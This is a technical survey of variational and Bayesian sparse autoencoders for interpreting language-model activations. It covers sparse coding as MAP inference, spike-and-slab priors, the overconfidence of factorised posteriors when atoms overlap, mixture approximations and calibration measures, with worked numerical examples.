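# Variational and Bayesian sparse autoencoders, and whether their uncertainty about active features is calibrated

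## Sparse codes, posteriors and calibration

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one to break each activation into parts that a person can interpret. At each layer, a language model turns every word it processes into a vector of numbers, called an activation. The SAE rewrites this vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Each direction is an atom, and the coordinate that holds its weight is a latent. Ideally, each latent tracks one feature, which is a property, such as "is written in French", that the larger network represents along a direction of its own.

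The dictionary is long because networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual model, in which the activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value, and most features are zero on any one input. When there are more directions than dimensions, they can't all be orthogonal, so evidence for one feature is partly evidence for others. This overlap makes it uncertain which features are present, and an ordinary SAE gives no measure of that uncertainty. Variational and Bayesian SAEs instead give a probability distribution over the latents. These probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that when a feature is given a probability of 0.8, it is present about 80% of the time.

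### How an SAE selects its latents

An SAE's encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a selection rule, which leaves a vector of non-negative latents f(x), most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent by its atom and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small, usually with some pressure towards fewer non-zero latents. L0 is the number of non-zero latents on an input. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, and aimed for an average L0 of 16, 32 or 64.

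Four selection rules are in common use. Suppose four latents have the values 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −0.4 before selection. A ReLU SAE zeroes the negative value and keeps the other three. During training, a penalty on the sum of the latents (the L1 norm) makes the code sparse by pushing most values below zero. The penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active, which Bussmann and colleagues give as a reason for the ReLU SAE's poorer reconstructions. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values, so with k = 2 it keeps 2.0 and 0.9. It keeps two latents on every input, however simple or complicated. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any value below it. With every threshold at 0.5, it also keeps 2.0 and 0.9, both at full size. Its training penalises L0 directly.

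BatchTopK, the fourth rule, pools the values from all inputs in a training batch and keeps the largest, k per input on average. Suppose k = 1 and the batch holds one other input, with values 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3. The two largest values in the pool are 2.0 and 0.9, both from the first input, so it gets two active latents and the other input gets none. Under this rule an input's code depends on the other inputs in its batch, so after training Bussmann and colleagues switch to one fixed threshold, the average over many batches of the smallest value kept. After this switch, a BatchTopK SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with a shared threshold. Their SAE activated a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others.

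The result in every case is a hard code, in which each latent is exactly zero or has one fixed value. That value estimates how much of the atom the activation contains, not how certain it is that the feature is active. A feature with a large value can be uncertain because a similar atom would fit nearly as well, and even a faint feature can be certain.

### Sparse coding as a search for one code

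SAEs descend from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed in the 1990s to model the visual system. Sparse coding has no encoder. For each activation x and a dictionary D it searches for the code z that minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z),

where R is a sparsity penalty, such as the L1 norm, and λ sets its weight. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, prove that this search is a piece of Bayesian inference with most of the inference left out. Assume that x equals Dz plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The negative log of the likelihood is then ‖x − Dz‖²/2σ² plus a constant. Assume also a prior over codes proportional to exp(−νR(z)), so that sparser codes are more probable before anyone has looked at x. By Bayes' rule the posterior, the distribution over codes given x, is proportional to likelihood times prior,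 and its negative log is

‖x − Dz‖²/2σ² + νR(z) + constant.

Multiplying through by 2σ² gives the sparse coding objective, with λ = 2σ²ν. Sparse coding therefore finds the most probable code under the posterior, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to SAEs and works out the prior that each selection rule implies.

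| SAE | What training penalises or fixes | Implied prior over the code |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sum of the latents | Every latent independent, with the same Laplace distribution (a sharp peak at zero and exponential tails) |
| TopK | Exactly K latents on | Every set of K latents equally likely, values uniform |
| JumpReLU | Number of latents on | Some distribution over the number on; every set of that size equally likely, values uniform |
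| BatchTopK | Average number on equal to K | As for JumpReLU, with the average held at K |

Few researchers chose these priors to express what they believed. With K = 32 and 16,384 latents, the TopK prior gives every latent the same 0.2% chance of being on, whether it stands for the word "the" or for a rare disease. All four priors also treat successive tokens (words or word pieces) as independent, although Lubana and colleagues found that the preceding 500 tokens explain up to 80% of the variance of a language model's activation.

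The oddities of the prior may not matter much for a hard code, but it matters how much information is lost by keeping only the most probable code. Training a probabilistic model properly requires integrating over all the codes that could have produced each activation, which is hard in high dimensions. *Convex Coding* (2012) describes a shortcut that replaces the integral with the integrand's maximum value. According to *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs* (2023), this makes the integration trivial and yields the familiar L1 objective. *Representation Learning* (2012) points out that fitting a dictionary to the most probable codes is not normal practice for models with hidden variables. It compares the method to k-means clustering, which assigns each point to one cluster where a Gaussian mixture model would spread it over several.

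A single atom of length 1 illustrates the loss of information. Let s be the projection of the activation on the atom, and let the latent be non-negative with an L1 penalty. The most probable value of the latent is s − σ²ν, or zero if that is negative. If σ² = 0.1 and ν = 5, a projection of 0.9 gives a latent of 0.4. If σ² = 0.01 and ν = 50, it also gives 0.4, because λ equals 1 in both cases and the optimisation problem is the same. Both posteriors are normal distributions centred on 0.4 and cut off at zero, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.32 before the cut and the second 0.10. The usual loss merges noise and prior into one coefficient, and the width of the posterior cannot be recovered from that coefficient.

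The Laplace prior also cannot express uncertainty about whether a latent is active. It is continuous, so both the prior and the posterior give zero probability to a latent being exactly zero, and the posterior probability that a latent is non-zero is 1 on every input. The code contains zeros only because it is taken from the posterior's peak, which can be exactly at zero.

The Bayesian reading is also optional. *Representation Learning* cites Rémi Gribonval's objection that, although an L1 penalty can be the log of a prior, other Bayesian accounts fit the same training criterion. A trained SAE does not come with a posterior, so anyone who wants one has to state and defend a prior and a noise model.

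### The probability that a latent is on

The simplest prior that gives a sensible answer makes each latent a switch, equal to 1 with prior probability π and to 0 otherwise. The posterior probability that the latent is on, given the input, is its inclusion probability. Take one isolated latent with an atom of length 1. Switching it on changes the squared error from ‖x‖² to ‖x‖² − 2s + 1, where s is again the projection, so the evidence in its favour is (2s − 1)/2σ², and

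log-odds of "on" = log(π/(1 − π)) + (s − 0.5)/σ².

Suppose a feature has a prior probability of 0.01 of being present, the noise variance is 0.1 and the projection is 0.9. The posterior log-odds are −4.595 + (0.9 − 0.5)/0.1 = −0.595, so the probability that the feature is present is about 0.36. The feature is more likely absent than present, even though the activation is much closer to the atom than to zero. A hard threshold at 0.5, halfway between zero and the atom, would mark it as present.

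Among 10,000 inputs, about 100 have the feature and 9,900 do not. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 seldom moves the projection of an input without the feature as far as 0.9, but such inputs are 99 times as common, so near 0.9 about 181 inputs lack the feature for every 100 that have it. Across all projections, the threshold at 0.5 detects 94 of the 100 true cases and gives 563 false alarms, so only one in seven detections is correct. The probability that the feature is present passes one half at a projection of 0.96. A threshold there gives 12 false alarms and misses 45 true cases.

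An SAE could learn a threshold of 0.96, but it would still mark the feature as "on" at both 0.97 and 1.5, where the probabilities that it is active are 0.53 and 0.996.

The figure of 0.36 depends on the stated assumptions as much as on the activation. Raising the prior to 0.1 changes it to 0.86. If the prior stays at 0.01, a noise variance of 0.05 gives 0.97 and a variance of 0.2 gives 0.07. Where atoms overlap, the log-odds of one latent also depend on which other latents are active.

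### Free energy and amortised inference

For one switch the posterior takes a line of arithmetic. For 16,384 switches, exact calculation means summing over 2^16,384 combinations, a number with more than 4,900 digits. Variational inference gets round the sum by choosing a simpler family of distributions and searching it for the member closest to the posterior. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, give the standard derivation. Write q for the approximate posterior. Its free energy is

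F = (expected reconstruction cost under q) + KL(q ‖ prior),

where the cost is the negative log-likelihood of the activation, averaged over codes from q, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. The negative of F is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The same quantity also equals KL(q ‖ true posterior) minus the log-probability of the activation under the model. That last term does not depend on q, so whatever lowers F brings q closer to the true posterior by the same amount, although nobody has computed the true posterior.

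In the running example q has one parameter, the probability r that the latent is on, and a few values show the trade (constants left out):

| r | Expected reconstruction cost | Divergence from the prior | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.01 | 0 | 4.01 |
| 0.36 | 2.61 | 1.01 | 3.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 3.82 | 4.27 |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 4.61 | 4.66 |

If the estimated probability that the feature is present stays at the prior, the divergence is zero but the activation is explained badly. Raising the probability to 1 explains the activation almost perfectly, but the divergence is then large because the feature is so improbable under the prior. The loss is lowest at 0.36, the probability that Bayes' rule gave.

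The optimum matches the posterior because the likelihood and divergence terms have equal weight. Many models multiply the divergence by a KL weight, β. In this example, that divides the evidence by β, so β = 2 halves the evidence to 2, giving log-odds of −4.595 + 2 and a probability of 0.07. Such a weight can be useful, for example to get cleaner features, but the output is then no longer the posterior under the stated prior and noise.

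One can minimise the free energy afresh for every input, or train an encoder to predict the answer in a single pass. The second approach, called amortised inference, moves the work of the search into training, so each new input takes little compute. Mencattini and colleagues also describe ordinary SAEs this way, except that an ordinary encoder predicts a most probable code, while a variational encoder predicts the parameters of a distribution. Both have an amortisation gap, the amount by which the encoder's answer scores worse than the best available one. In a variational model, this gap means that a predicted probability of 0.36 may be wrong even when the prior, the noise model and the dictionary are all correct, because a single pass through a simple encoder cannot in general reproduce the exact probability.

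### Four codes from one model

In a paper on a Bayesian SAE, "the code" can mean any of four things, and all four differ in the running example.

| Code | What it is | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable | Peak of the posterior | 0 |
| Hard | Output of a fixed selection rule, here a threshold at 0.5 | On |
| Expected | Average over the posterior | 0.36 |
| Sampled | One random draw from the posterior | 1 in 36% of draws, otherwise 0 |

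The most probable code, a sampled code and the expected code differ more as the dictionary grows. If 16,384 independent latents each have an inclusion probability of 0.001 on some input, the most probable code has every latent off, yet the chance that they are all off is 0.999 to the power 16,384, less than one in ten million. A sampled code has about 16 latents on, a different set each time. The expected code has 0.001 in every place, so its L0 is 16,384, even though the expected number of active latents is about 16. Bussmann and colleagues allowed a total L0 of 16 in their sparsest setting. A count of latents with a probability above one half would be zero and would show none of this.

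Reconstruction quality also depends on the choice. Vafaii and colleagues split the expected squared error of a sampled code into the error of the expected code and a variance term, which is r(1 − r) for a single on-off latent with an atom of length 1. In the example, the expected code leaves a squared error of 0.29 along the atom, and a sampled code leaves 0.52 on average. The expected code has a lower error because it uses a value of 0.36, even though the model only allows the latent to be 0 or 1. An SAE may therefore reconstruct well from expected codes that mix several explanations, even when none of those explanations would reconstruct well alone.

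### Active on this input, or used at all

"Active" can mean that a latent is on for a particular input, or that it comes on at all across the data set. Shi and colleagues use "activation probability" for the share of all inputs on which a feature is non-zero. In the running example this is 0.01, while the inclusion probability on the one input was 0.36. If the model is right, a latent's inclusion probabilities average out to its prior over many inputs, so an average of 0.05 for a latent with a prior of 0.01 indicates an error.

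Researchers usually address the second question by counting dead latents. Vafaii and colleagues count a latent as active on an input if its probability exceeds 0.5, and as dead if that never happens on any of a million test inputs. A latent with probability 0.4 on a thousand inputs and near zero on the rest would count as dead, even though, if those probabilities are accurate, it was on for about 400 of the thousand. A latent can also be used regularly across the data while its probability on a given input is badly wrong. Evidence that a method finds the right set of useful latents therefore doesn't show that its probabilities on individual inputs are accurate.

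### Calibration and its measures

Probabilities are calibrated if, for every p, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases assigned probability p. For an SAE, a case is a pair of one latent and one input, and the event is that the latent's feature is present on that input. Checking calibration requires knowing whether the feature is actually present, which is easy with synthetic data and hard with a real network.

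*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) uses "calibrated" in another sense. It sets a firing threshold for each latent by an equal-error-rate procedure, which balances false alarms against misses and makes on-off decisions reproducible. A threshold calibrated this way need not come with a calibrated probability. In the running example, the threshold would be exactly 0.5, giving false alarms in 5.7% of absent cases and missing 5.7% of present cases. At that threshold, six out of seven "on" verdicts are false.

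The standard way to show calibration is a reliability curve, which groups cases into bins by stated probability, often ten of equal width, and plots each bin's observed frequency against its average stated probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean the model overstates the probability, as when a feature is present in only half the cases in a bin around 0.8. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the curve as the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases.

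ECE does not measure whether the probabilities are informative. If a feature is present on 1% of inputs, a model that gives 0.01 on every input has an ECE of zero, but its forecasts do not help identify which inputs contain the feature. The model lacks sharpness, which is how far the stated probabilities move from the average towards 0 and 1. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, and a hard code, read as a forecast of 0 or 1, is as sharp as possible. The Brier score reflects both calibration and sharpness. It is the average of (r − z)², where r is the stated probability and z is 1 if the feature was present and 0 if not, and lower is better. For a calibrated model it equals the average of r(1 − r), so only sharper forecasts can improve it.

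For the isolated latent one can work out all of this under the stated prior and noise:

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.01 | 0 | 0.0099 |
| Exact posterior probability | 0 | 0.0046 |
| Most probable code (on above 0.96) | 0.0057 | 0.0057 |
| Hard code (on above 0.5) | 0.057 | 0.057 |

As a forecast, the hard code with its halfway threshold does worse than a model that doesn't use the input. The most probable code does nearly as well as the exact posterior. In this simple setting, where the prior and noise are known exactly, most of the gain comes from setting the threshold correctly, and the probabilities add a modest improvement.

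Sparse codes also make it easy for ECE to be low when the high probabilities are poorly calibrated. Nearly all pairs of latent and input have a probability close to zero, and nearly all of those probabilities are correct. If one pair in a thousand has a stated probability of 0.8 but the feature is present in only 40% of those pairs, the error rises by just 0.0004, even though those are the cases a user would act on. Pooling latents can also hide miscalibration. If one latent is right 60% of the time at 0.8 and another is right every time at 0.8, a bin with equal numbers from each looks perfectly calibrated. A low ECE over a whole dictionary is therefore weak evidence about any single latent, and the upper end of the reliability curve needs to be checked separately.

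## Spike-and-slab sparse coding and what factorised posteriors lose

An on-off latent has a clear inclusion probability, but it always has the same size when it is on, whereas most real features vary in strength. A spike-and-slab prior allows for this by giving each latent both a switch and a magnitude. Sheikh, Shelton and Lücke (2012), in *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, compare it to a piano, where a key is either pressed or not, and a pressed key can sound loud or soft. Statisticians had used such priors since the 1980s to choose variables for regression. Today's Bayesian SAEs originate from the machine-learning models of 2011 and 2012.

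### A switch and a magnitude

Write hᵢ for the switch of latent i, mᵢ for its magnitude and dᵢ for its atom, which has length 1. Goodfellow, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Large-Scale Feature Learning With Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding*, call their model S3C. In slightly simplified form it assumes that

- hᵢ is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise;
- mᵢ, if the switch is on, is normal with mean μ and variance τ²;
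- x is the sum of hᵢmᵢdᵢ over all latents, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ².

Each latent is zᵢ = hᵢmᵢ. It is exactly zero with probability 1 − π (the spike) and otherwise comes from a broad normal distribution (the slab). An L1 penalty ties the sparsity of the code to the shrinkage of active latents. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted to control the two separately, so in S3C π controls sparsity and the slab's mean and variance control shrinkage.

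For one isolated latent with a slab centred on zero, the posterior is still easy to compute. Let s be the projection of the activation on the atom, as before. If the latent is on, its magnitude has posterior variance v = 1/(1/σ² + 1/τ²) and posterior mean m̂ = vs/σ². Then

log-odds of "on" = log(π/(1 − π)) − ½ log(1 + τ²/σ²) + m̂²/2v.

In the earlier example, the prior was 0.01, the noise variance 0.1 and the projection 0.9. With a slab variance of 1, the log-odds are −4.60 − 1.20 + 3.68 = −2.11, so the inclusion probability is 0.11, compared with 0.36 when the magnitude had to be 1. The slab spreads its probability over many magnitudes and gives less to any particular one, which weakens the evidence that the latent is on. If the latent is on, the posterior puts its magnitude at about 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.30.

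The choice of slab affects the inclusion probability. *Comparing Spike and Slab Priors for Bayesian Variable Selection* (Malsiner-Walli and Wagner, 2018) tested five priors on 100 simulated regression data sets with strong, weak and zero effects. The strong effects had an inclusion probability of about 1 under all five priors. For one of the weak effects, the probability exceeded one half in 23 data sets under one slab and in 38 under another. For one of the zero effects, the counts were 8 and 24. Two of the priors replace the spike at zero with a very narrow normal distribution. Under these priors no coefficient is exactly zero, so the inclusion probability is the probability that the coefficient came from the wider distribution.

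### Why exact inference needs every pattern

Once the on-off pattern is fixed, everything left in the model is normal, and Sheikh and colleagues integrate out the magnitudes exactly. The posterior probability of a pattern h is proportional to

(prior probability of h) × N(x; D_h μ, σ²I + τ²D_h D_hᵀ),

where D_h contains only the atoms that are on, μ here is the vector of their slab means, and N is the normal density. The inclusion probability of latent i is the sum of these posterior probabilities over every pattern in which hᵢ = 1. With 10 latents there are 1,024 patterns to score, but an SAE has far too many, as the previous section showed.

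If the atoms were orthogonal, the sum would split into a separate calculation for each latent. Overlapping atoms prevent this because evidence for one latent lowers the probability of another that would explain the same data, an effect called explaining away. Goodfellow and colleagues count this effect as an advantage of S3C over the restricted Boltzmann machine, an older network for learning features, in which similar atoms become active together.

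This competition gives the posterior a separate peak for each good explanation. Sheikh and colleagues point out that a Laplace prior gives a posterior with a single peak, while under a spike-and-slab prior the number of peaks can grow exponentially with the number of latents. A method that reports only the most probable code therefore discards more under a spike-and-slab prior than under a Laplace prior.

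### The factorised approximation in S3C

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the sum with variational EM, which alternates between fitting an approximate posterior to each input (the E-step) and using those posteriors to improve the dictionary and the other parameters (the M-step). Their approximate posterior is factorised, meaning that it treats different latents as independent given the input, although it keeps each switch tied to its own magnitude.

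Each latent then has two numbers to fit, its inclusion probability rᵢ and its mean magnitude m̂ᵢ. Let eᵢ be the part of the activation left over after subtracting the expected contribution rⱼm̂ⱼdⱼ of every other latent j. The best values for latent i, with the others held fixed, are

m̂ᵢ = (μ/τ² + dᵢ·eᵢ/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

log-odds of rᵢ = log(π/(1 − π)) + (m̂ᵢ dᵢ·eᵢ − m̂ᵢ²/2)/σ² − (m̂ᵢ − μ)²/2τ² − ½ log(1 + τ²/σ²).

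These are fixed-point equations. Each latent's solution depends on the others', so the algorithm applies the equations repeatedly until the values settle. Updating one latent at a time always improves the approximation, but it was too slow for thousands of latents. Goodfellow and colleagues instead updated all of them at once on a GPU, moved each only part of the way to its new value, and limited sign changes in the magnitudes. These parallel updates aren't guaranteed to improve the approximation at every step, but they worked in practice.

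They used it to train more than 8,000 atoms on small colour images. In a trained model with 6,000 latents, 99.7% of the inclusion probabilities were below 0.01, so about 18 latents per image patch were above that level. They then used the inclusion probabilities as features for a classifier. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, the classifier's accuracy was 78.3%, about the same as with ordinary sparse coding. It did better than sparse coding over a wide range of smaller training sets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and fewer examples of each, its accuracy was 51.3%, compared with 48.7% for the best sparse coding set-up.

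These results show that the probabilities carry useful information about the images, but not that they are calibrated, because a linear classifier can rescale its inputs. If every stated probability were twice the true one, the classifier could halve its weights and make the same predictions.

### Two overlapping atoms

An example with two latents shows what the independence assumption does. Suppose their atoms have an overlap (dot product) of 0.9, each latent is on with prior probability 0.05, and the noise variance is 0.1. The activation lies midway between the atoms, at (d₁ + d₂)/2. To keep the arithmetic short, we fix both magnitudes at 1, so each latent is simply on or off.

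With only four patterns, the exact posterior is easy to compute. Each active latent multiplies a pattern's weight by the prior odds of 1/19, and reducing the squared error by r multiplies the weight by exp(r/0.2).

| Pattern | Squared error | Weight | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.95 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Only the first on | 0.05 | 4.74 | 0.452 |
| Only the second on | 0.05 | 4.74 | 0.452 |
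| Both on | 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |

The two latents each have an inclusion probability of 0.45, and the probability that exactly one of them is on is 0.90. Under this posterior, it is very likely that one feature is present, but both are equally likely to be the one.

For the factorised posterior, the projection on each atom is 0.95 and the equations reduce to

log-odds of r₁ = log(0.05/0.95) + (0.95 − 0.5 − 0.9r₂)/0.1 = 1.556 − 9r₂

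log-odds of r₂ = 1.556 − 9r₁.

Start both latents at the prior and update the first one first:

| Round | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.751 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.819 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.822 | 0.003 |

The values settle at 0.82 for whichever latent is updated first and 0.003 for the other. The activation is symmetric in the two latents, so only the update order determines which one gets 0.82.

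A third solution puts both latents at 0.28, but it is unstable. Simultaneous updates like S3C's, which move halfway to the new values each time, would settle there only if the latents started exactly equal. Any difference between them would lead to one of the lopsided solutions.

The lopsided answer optimises the free energy among independent distributions, so it is not a failure of the search. An independent distribution that gave each latent its correct probability of 0.45 would put a probability of 0.45² = 0.20 on both being on, which is almost impossible under the exact posterior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the free energy penalises this mistake heavily, and is 1.41 for that distribution but only 0.60 for the lopsided one. Restarting the search doesn't help, because the two lopsided solutions have the same free energy.

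The factorised posterior still puts the probability that exactly one latent is on at 0.82, close to the exact value of 0.90, so a check on the number of active latents would find little wrong. Checking reconstruction error would not reveal the problem either, because each atom alone leaves the same squared error of 0.05.

The factorised posterior's individual probabilities are badly miscalibrated. If the model's assumptions hold, each feature is present in 45% of inputs with this activation, but the factorised posterior gives one a probability of 0.82 and the other 0.003. Its average Brier score on these inputs is 0.417, against 0.248 for the exact posterior. Ignoring the activation and using the prior of 0.05 for both features would score slightly better, at 0.410.

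Factorised posteriors are not always overconfident in this way. With an overlap of 0.5 and the activation again midway, the equations have a single solution, which gives each latent a probability of 0.19 when the exact value is 0.28. The approximation underestimates both probabilities until the overlap passes about 0.59, where lopsided solutions appear that assign one latent nearly all the probability.

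### Keeping a few patterns

Sheikh and colleagues' truncated EM drops the independence assumption and instead limits the number of patterns it considers. For each input, it scores every latent by how well that latent alone would explain the activation, and keeps the best few. It then lists every pattern that uses only these latents, with up to a set number on at once, adds every pattern with a single latent on, and computes the exact posterior weight of each. It rescales these weights to sum to 1 and gives all other patterns zero weight. One of their image experiments has 400 latents, and keeping the best ten with up to five on at once leaves 1,028 patterns out of about 10¹²⁰.

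In the two-atom example, it is enough to keep the three patterns with at most one latent on. They contain all but 0.0003 of the posterior probability, and both inclusion probabilities stay at 0.45. The divergence from the exact posterior is −log Q, where Q is the share of the exact posterior probability in the kept patterns. On synthetic data with 10 or 12 latents, few enough to compute the full posterior, Sheikh and colleagues found an average Q above 0.99.

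They also compared truncated EM with the factorised method of Titsias and Lázaro-Gredilla (2011) on separating mixed signals, where the aim is to recover the true mixing directions. An error of 0 means perfect recovery. On a benchmark with 500 data points, truncated EM had an error of 0.13 and the factorised method 0.23. On another with only 200 points, the factorised method had the lower error, 0.21 against 0.27. As the true directions became less orthogonal, truncated EM kept an advantage on two of three benchmarks and tied on the third.

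Sheikh and colleagues interpret this as a bias that others had already described, in which training with a factorised posterior favours orthogonal atoms because they make the independence assumption true. If so, the approximation affects the dictionary as well as the probabilities. However, the two methods also differ in their priors and in how they treat uncertainty about the parameters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of factorisation.

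Listing the possible patterns of active latents is hard for an SAE because many latents can be on together. With 16 candidate latents there are 65,536 patterns, which is feasible for a single input, but with 64 there are about 2 × 10¹⁹. Some of the BatchTopK SAEs described earlier had an average L0 of 64. The list can only be short when few latents are active or when most of the active ones are clearly active.

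### Mixtures of factorised posteriors

Averaging several factorised posteriors is another way to keep competing explanations. *Adaptive mixture variational inference for spike-and-slab regression* (Li, Golub and Lu, 2026) develops this for regression, where the predictors correspond to atoms and the response corresponds to the activation. The latents are independent within each component of the mixture, but averaging over components makes them dependent.

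The two-atom example needs only two components. An equal average of the two lopsided solutions gives each latent a probability of 0.41 and cuts the divergence from 0.60 to 0.04. If the components are then allowed to change, one gives the latents probabilities of 0.905 and 0.0003, the other reverses these values, and the mixture matches the exact posterior. Li and colleagues give this kind of adjustment as the reason to refit the old components whenever their algorithm adds a new one, since a component that had to cover several explanations alone can then specialise.

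The tests of the method used simulated data with ten predictors, for which the exact posterior could be computed. In the harder design, six predictors formed two groups of three, and only one predictor in each group had a real effect. The table gives the mean error in the inclusion probabilities at three levels of correlation within the groups.

| Correlation | Factorised, best of ten starts | Mixture, all components refitted | Mixture, old components fixed |
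|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.042 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 0.9 | 0.110 | 0.073 | 0.068 |
| 0.99 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.132 |

The factorised fit's error grows fivefold as the predictors become more correlated, as the two-atom example would suggest. Mixtures reduce this error at every level of correlation, but much of it remains at 0.99. At that level, adding new components to a fixed mixture gave better probabilities than refitting all the components. The average error in predicting new data differed by less than 6% between the factorised fit and either mixture, so prediction error alone would barely distinguish the methods.

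Li and colleagues also prove that a mixture of K components can lower the divergence by at most log K compared with the best single factorised posterior. Suppose an activation contained ten separate ambiguous pairs like the one above. The factorised posterior would have a divergence of about 6.0, and a mixture of ten components could remove at most 2.3 of it. Matching the posterior exactly by listing the combinations would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 components. Mixtures are also slow to fit. With 100 predictors, every fit in the paper reached its time limit, and the average improvement in inclusion probabilities was too small to distinguish from zero. An SAE has thousands of latents and would need a new mixture for every token.

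### Encoders that predict the switch

S3C, truncated EM and these mixtures all solve a new problem for each input. Variational sparse coding, which Tonolini and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead trains an encoder to predict the spike-and-slab posterior in one pass. Solomon, Leburu and Chung (2026), in *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the model and build on it. For each latent, the encoder outputs an inclusion probability r, a mean magnitude m̂ and a variance v. With a standard normal slab in the prior, the divergence term of the free energy is the sum over latents of

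r log(r/π) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − π)) + (r/2)(v + m̂² − 1 − log v).

The first two terms penalise moving the switch away from its prior, just as they would for an on-off latent. The last term is the penalty for specifying a magnitude, weighted by the probability that the latent is on. If the isolated latent above, with m̂ = 0.82 and v = 0.09, were certainly on, the penalty would be 4.61 for the switch and 1.08 for the magnitude.

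The formula is a sum over latents because both the prior and the encoder's output are factorised. Such an encoder therefore has the same limitation as S3C. Even if it always found the best factorised posterior, it would report 0.82 and 0.003 for the two-atom activation, and its training would determine which latent got the higher number. In practice, the encoder also has an amortisation gap. Training also requires gradients through random on-off draws, which have none. Relaxed gates solve this by letting the switch take values between 0 and 1.

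Prokhorov, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Sparse Sentence Encoding without Supervision*, applied a spike-and-slab encoder to text. In their model the switch probability has its own prior, which let them control sparsity more reliably than an earlier sparse model allowed. A classifier using the sparse codes was generally about as accurate as one using dense codes. However, to stop the decoder from ignoring the code, they gave the KL terms weights below 1. Such weights exaggerate the evidence. In the on-off example from the previous section, a KL weight of 0.5 would raise the inclusion probability from 0.36 to 0.97.

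Solomon and colleagues use the spike-and-slab encoder for inverse problems in a system called vsPAIR. It encodes the clean image with a spike-and-slab encoder and the measurement with an ordinary variational one, then learns a map from the measurement's code to the image's code. They tested it on reconstructing images from CT scans, filling in missing parts of images, and inferring the starting state of a heat equation. They report competitive reconstructions, and uncertainty that tends to concentrate on identifiable features of the image. The spike-and-slab code separates uncertainty about whether a feature is present, given by r, from uncertainty about its size, given by v.

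The map's training loss can include an optional penalty proportional to r(1 − r), which Solomon and colleagues added to push the predicted switches towards 0 or 1. This penalty worsens calibration. If a latent is on in 70% of the images compatible with some measurement, the best prediction under their squared-error loss is 0.7 without the penalty, but 0.9 with a penalty weight of 0.5. They say that vsPAIR does not aim for calibrated uncertainty, and that its probabilities mainly reflect how the model has organised its code.

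## The variational sparse autoencoder with a Gaussian posterior

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is the standard neural network for amortised variational inference. Its encoder gives each latent a normal distribution, with no switch like the one in the spike-and-slab encoder. During training, the model samples a value from each distribution, and the decoder reconstructs the input from the sampled values. In an August post, Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) added this sampling step to an SAE and called the result a variational sparse autoencoder (vSAE).

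Baker and colleagues wanted a better-organised dictionary and weren't aiming for calibrated probabilities. In an ordinary SAE, a latent picks out one point along its atom. Sampling blurs that point into an area. They expected this to move atoms apart so that their areas didn't overlap, while related features that tend to be active together would settle near each other.

A short calculation counts against the first effect. Suppose every latent goes to the decoder with a mean μᵢ plus independent noise of variance 1. The expected squared error is then

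E‖x − Dz‖² = ‖x − Dμ‖² + Σᵢ‖dᵢ‖².

The noise adds the squared lengths of the atoms but no term that depends on the angles between them, because the product of two independent noise terms averages to zero. If the atoms have length 1, the noise adds the same constant whether they are orthogonal or nearly parallel, so any pressure on the angles has to come from elsewhere in the model.

A selection rule could supply some pressure, but probably toward more similar atoms, which is the opposite of what the original hypothesis predicts. Suppose the activation equals one atom and the noise causes another to be selected in its place, also with value 1. The squared error is 2 if the atoms are orthogonal and only 0.2 if their overlap is 0.9, so random swaps do least harm between similar atoms. At k = 64, Baker and colleagues did find slightly more similar atoms in the vSAE, with a cosine similarity of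 0.0058 between active atoms, compared with 0.0001 in a TopK SAE. At k = 512 the two models were nearly the same. Both figures at k = 64 are tiny, so they are weak evidence for any pressure, and they don't support the original hypothesis.

### From toy data to a language model

The group had first tried the variational approach in June 2025 on synthetic data with 32 latents, some of them correlated. In all six test cases, a VAE with a Gaussian prior had a lower squared error than an SAE with an L1 penalty, typically by 20–30%. It also had more active latents (12 to 15 of the 32, compared with 8 to 12), which would lower the error anyway. The group mainly claimed that a prior with correlated latents recovered the true features more cleanly than one with independent latents. However, they reported only reconstruction errors and counts of active latents, which don't measure recovery of the true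 features.

There is also a general reason to doubt that a learned Gaussian covariance helps find features. If the latents have covariance Σ, the activations Dz have the same distribution as activations from independent latents with the dictionary DΣ^½, so the data fit both descriptions equally well. Sparse priors avoid this problem because mixing sparse latents generally makes them less sparse.

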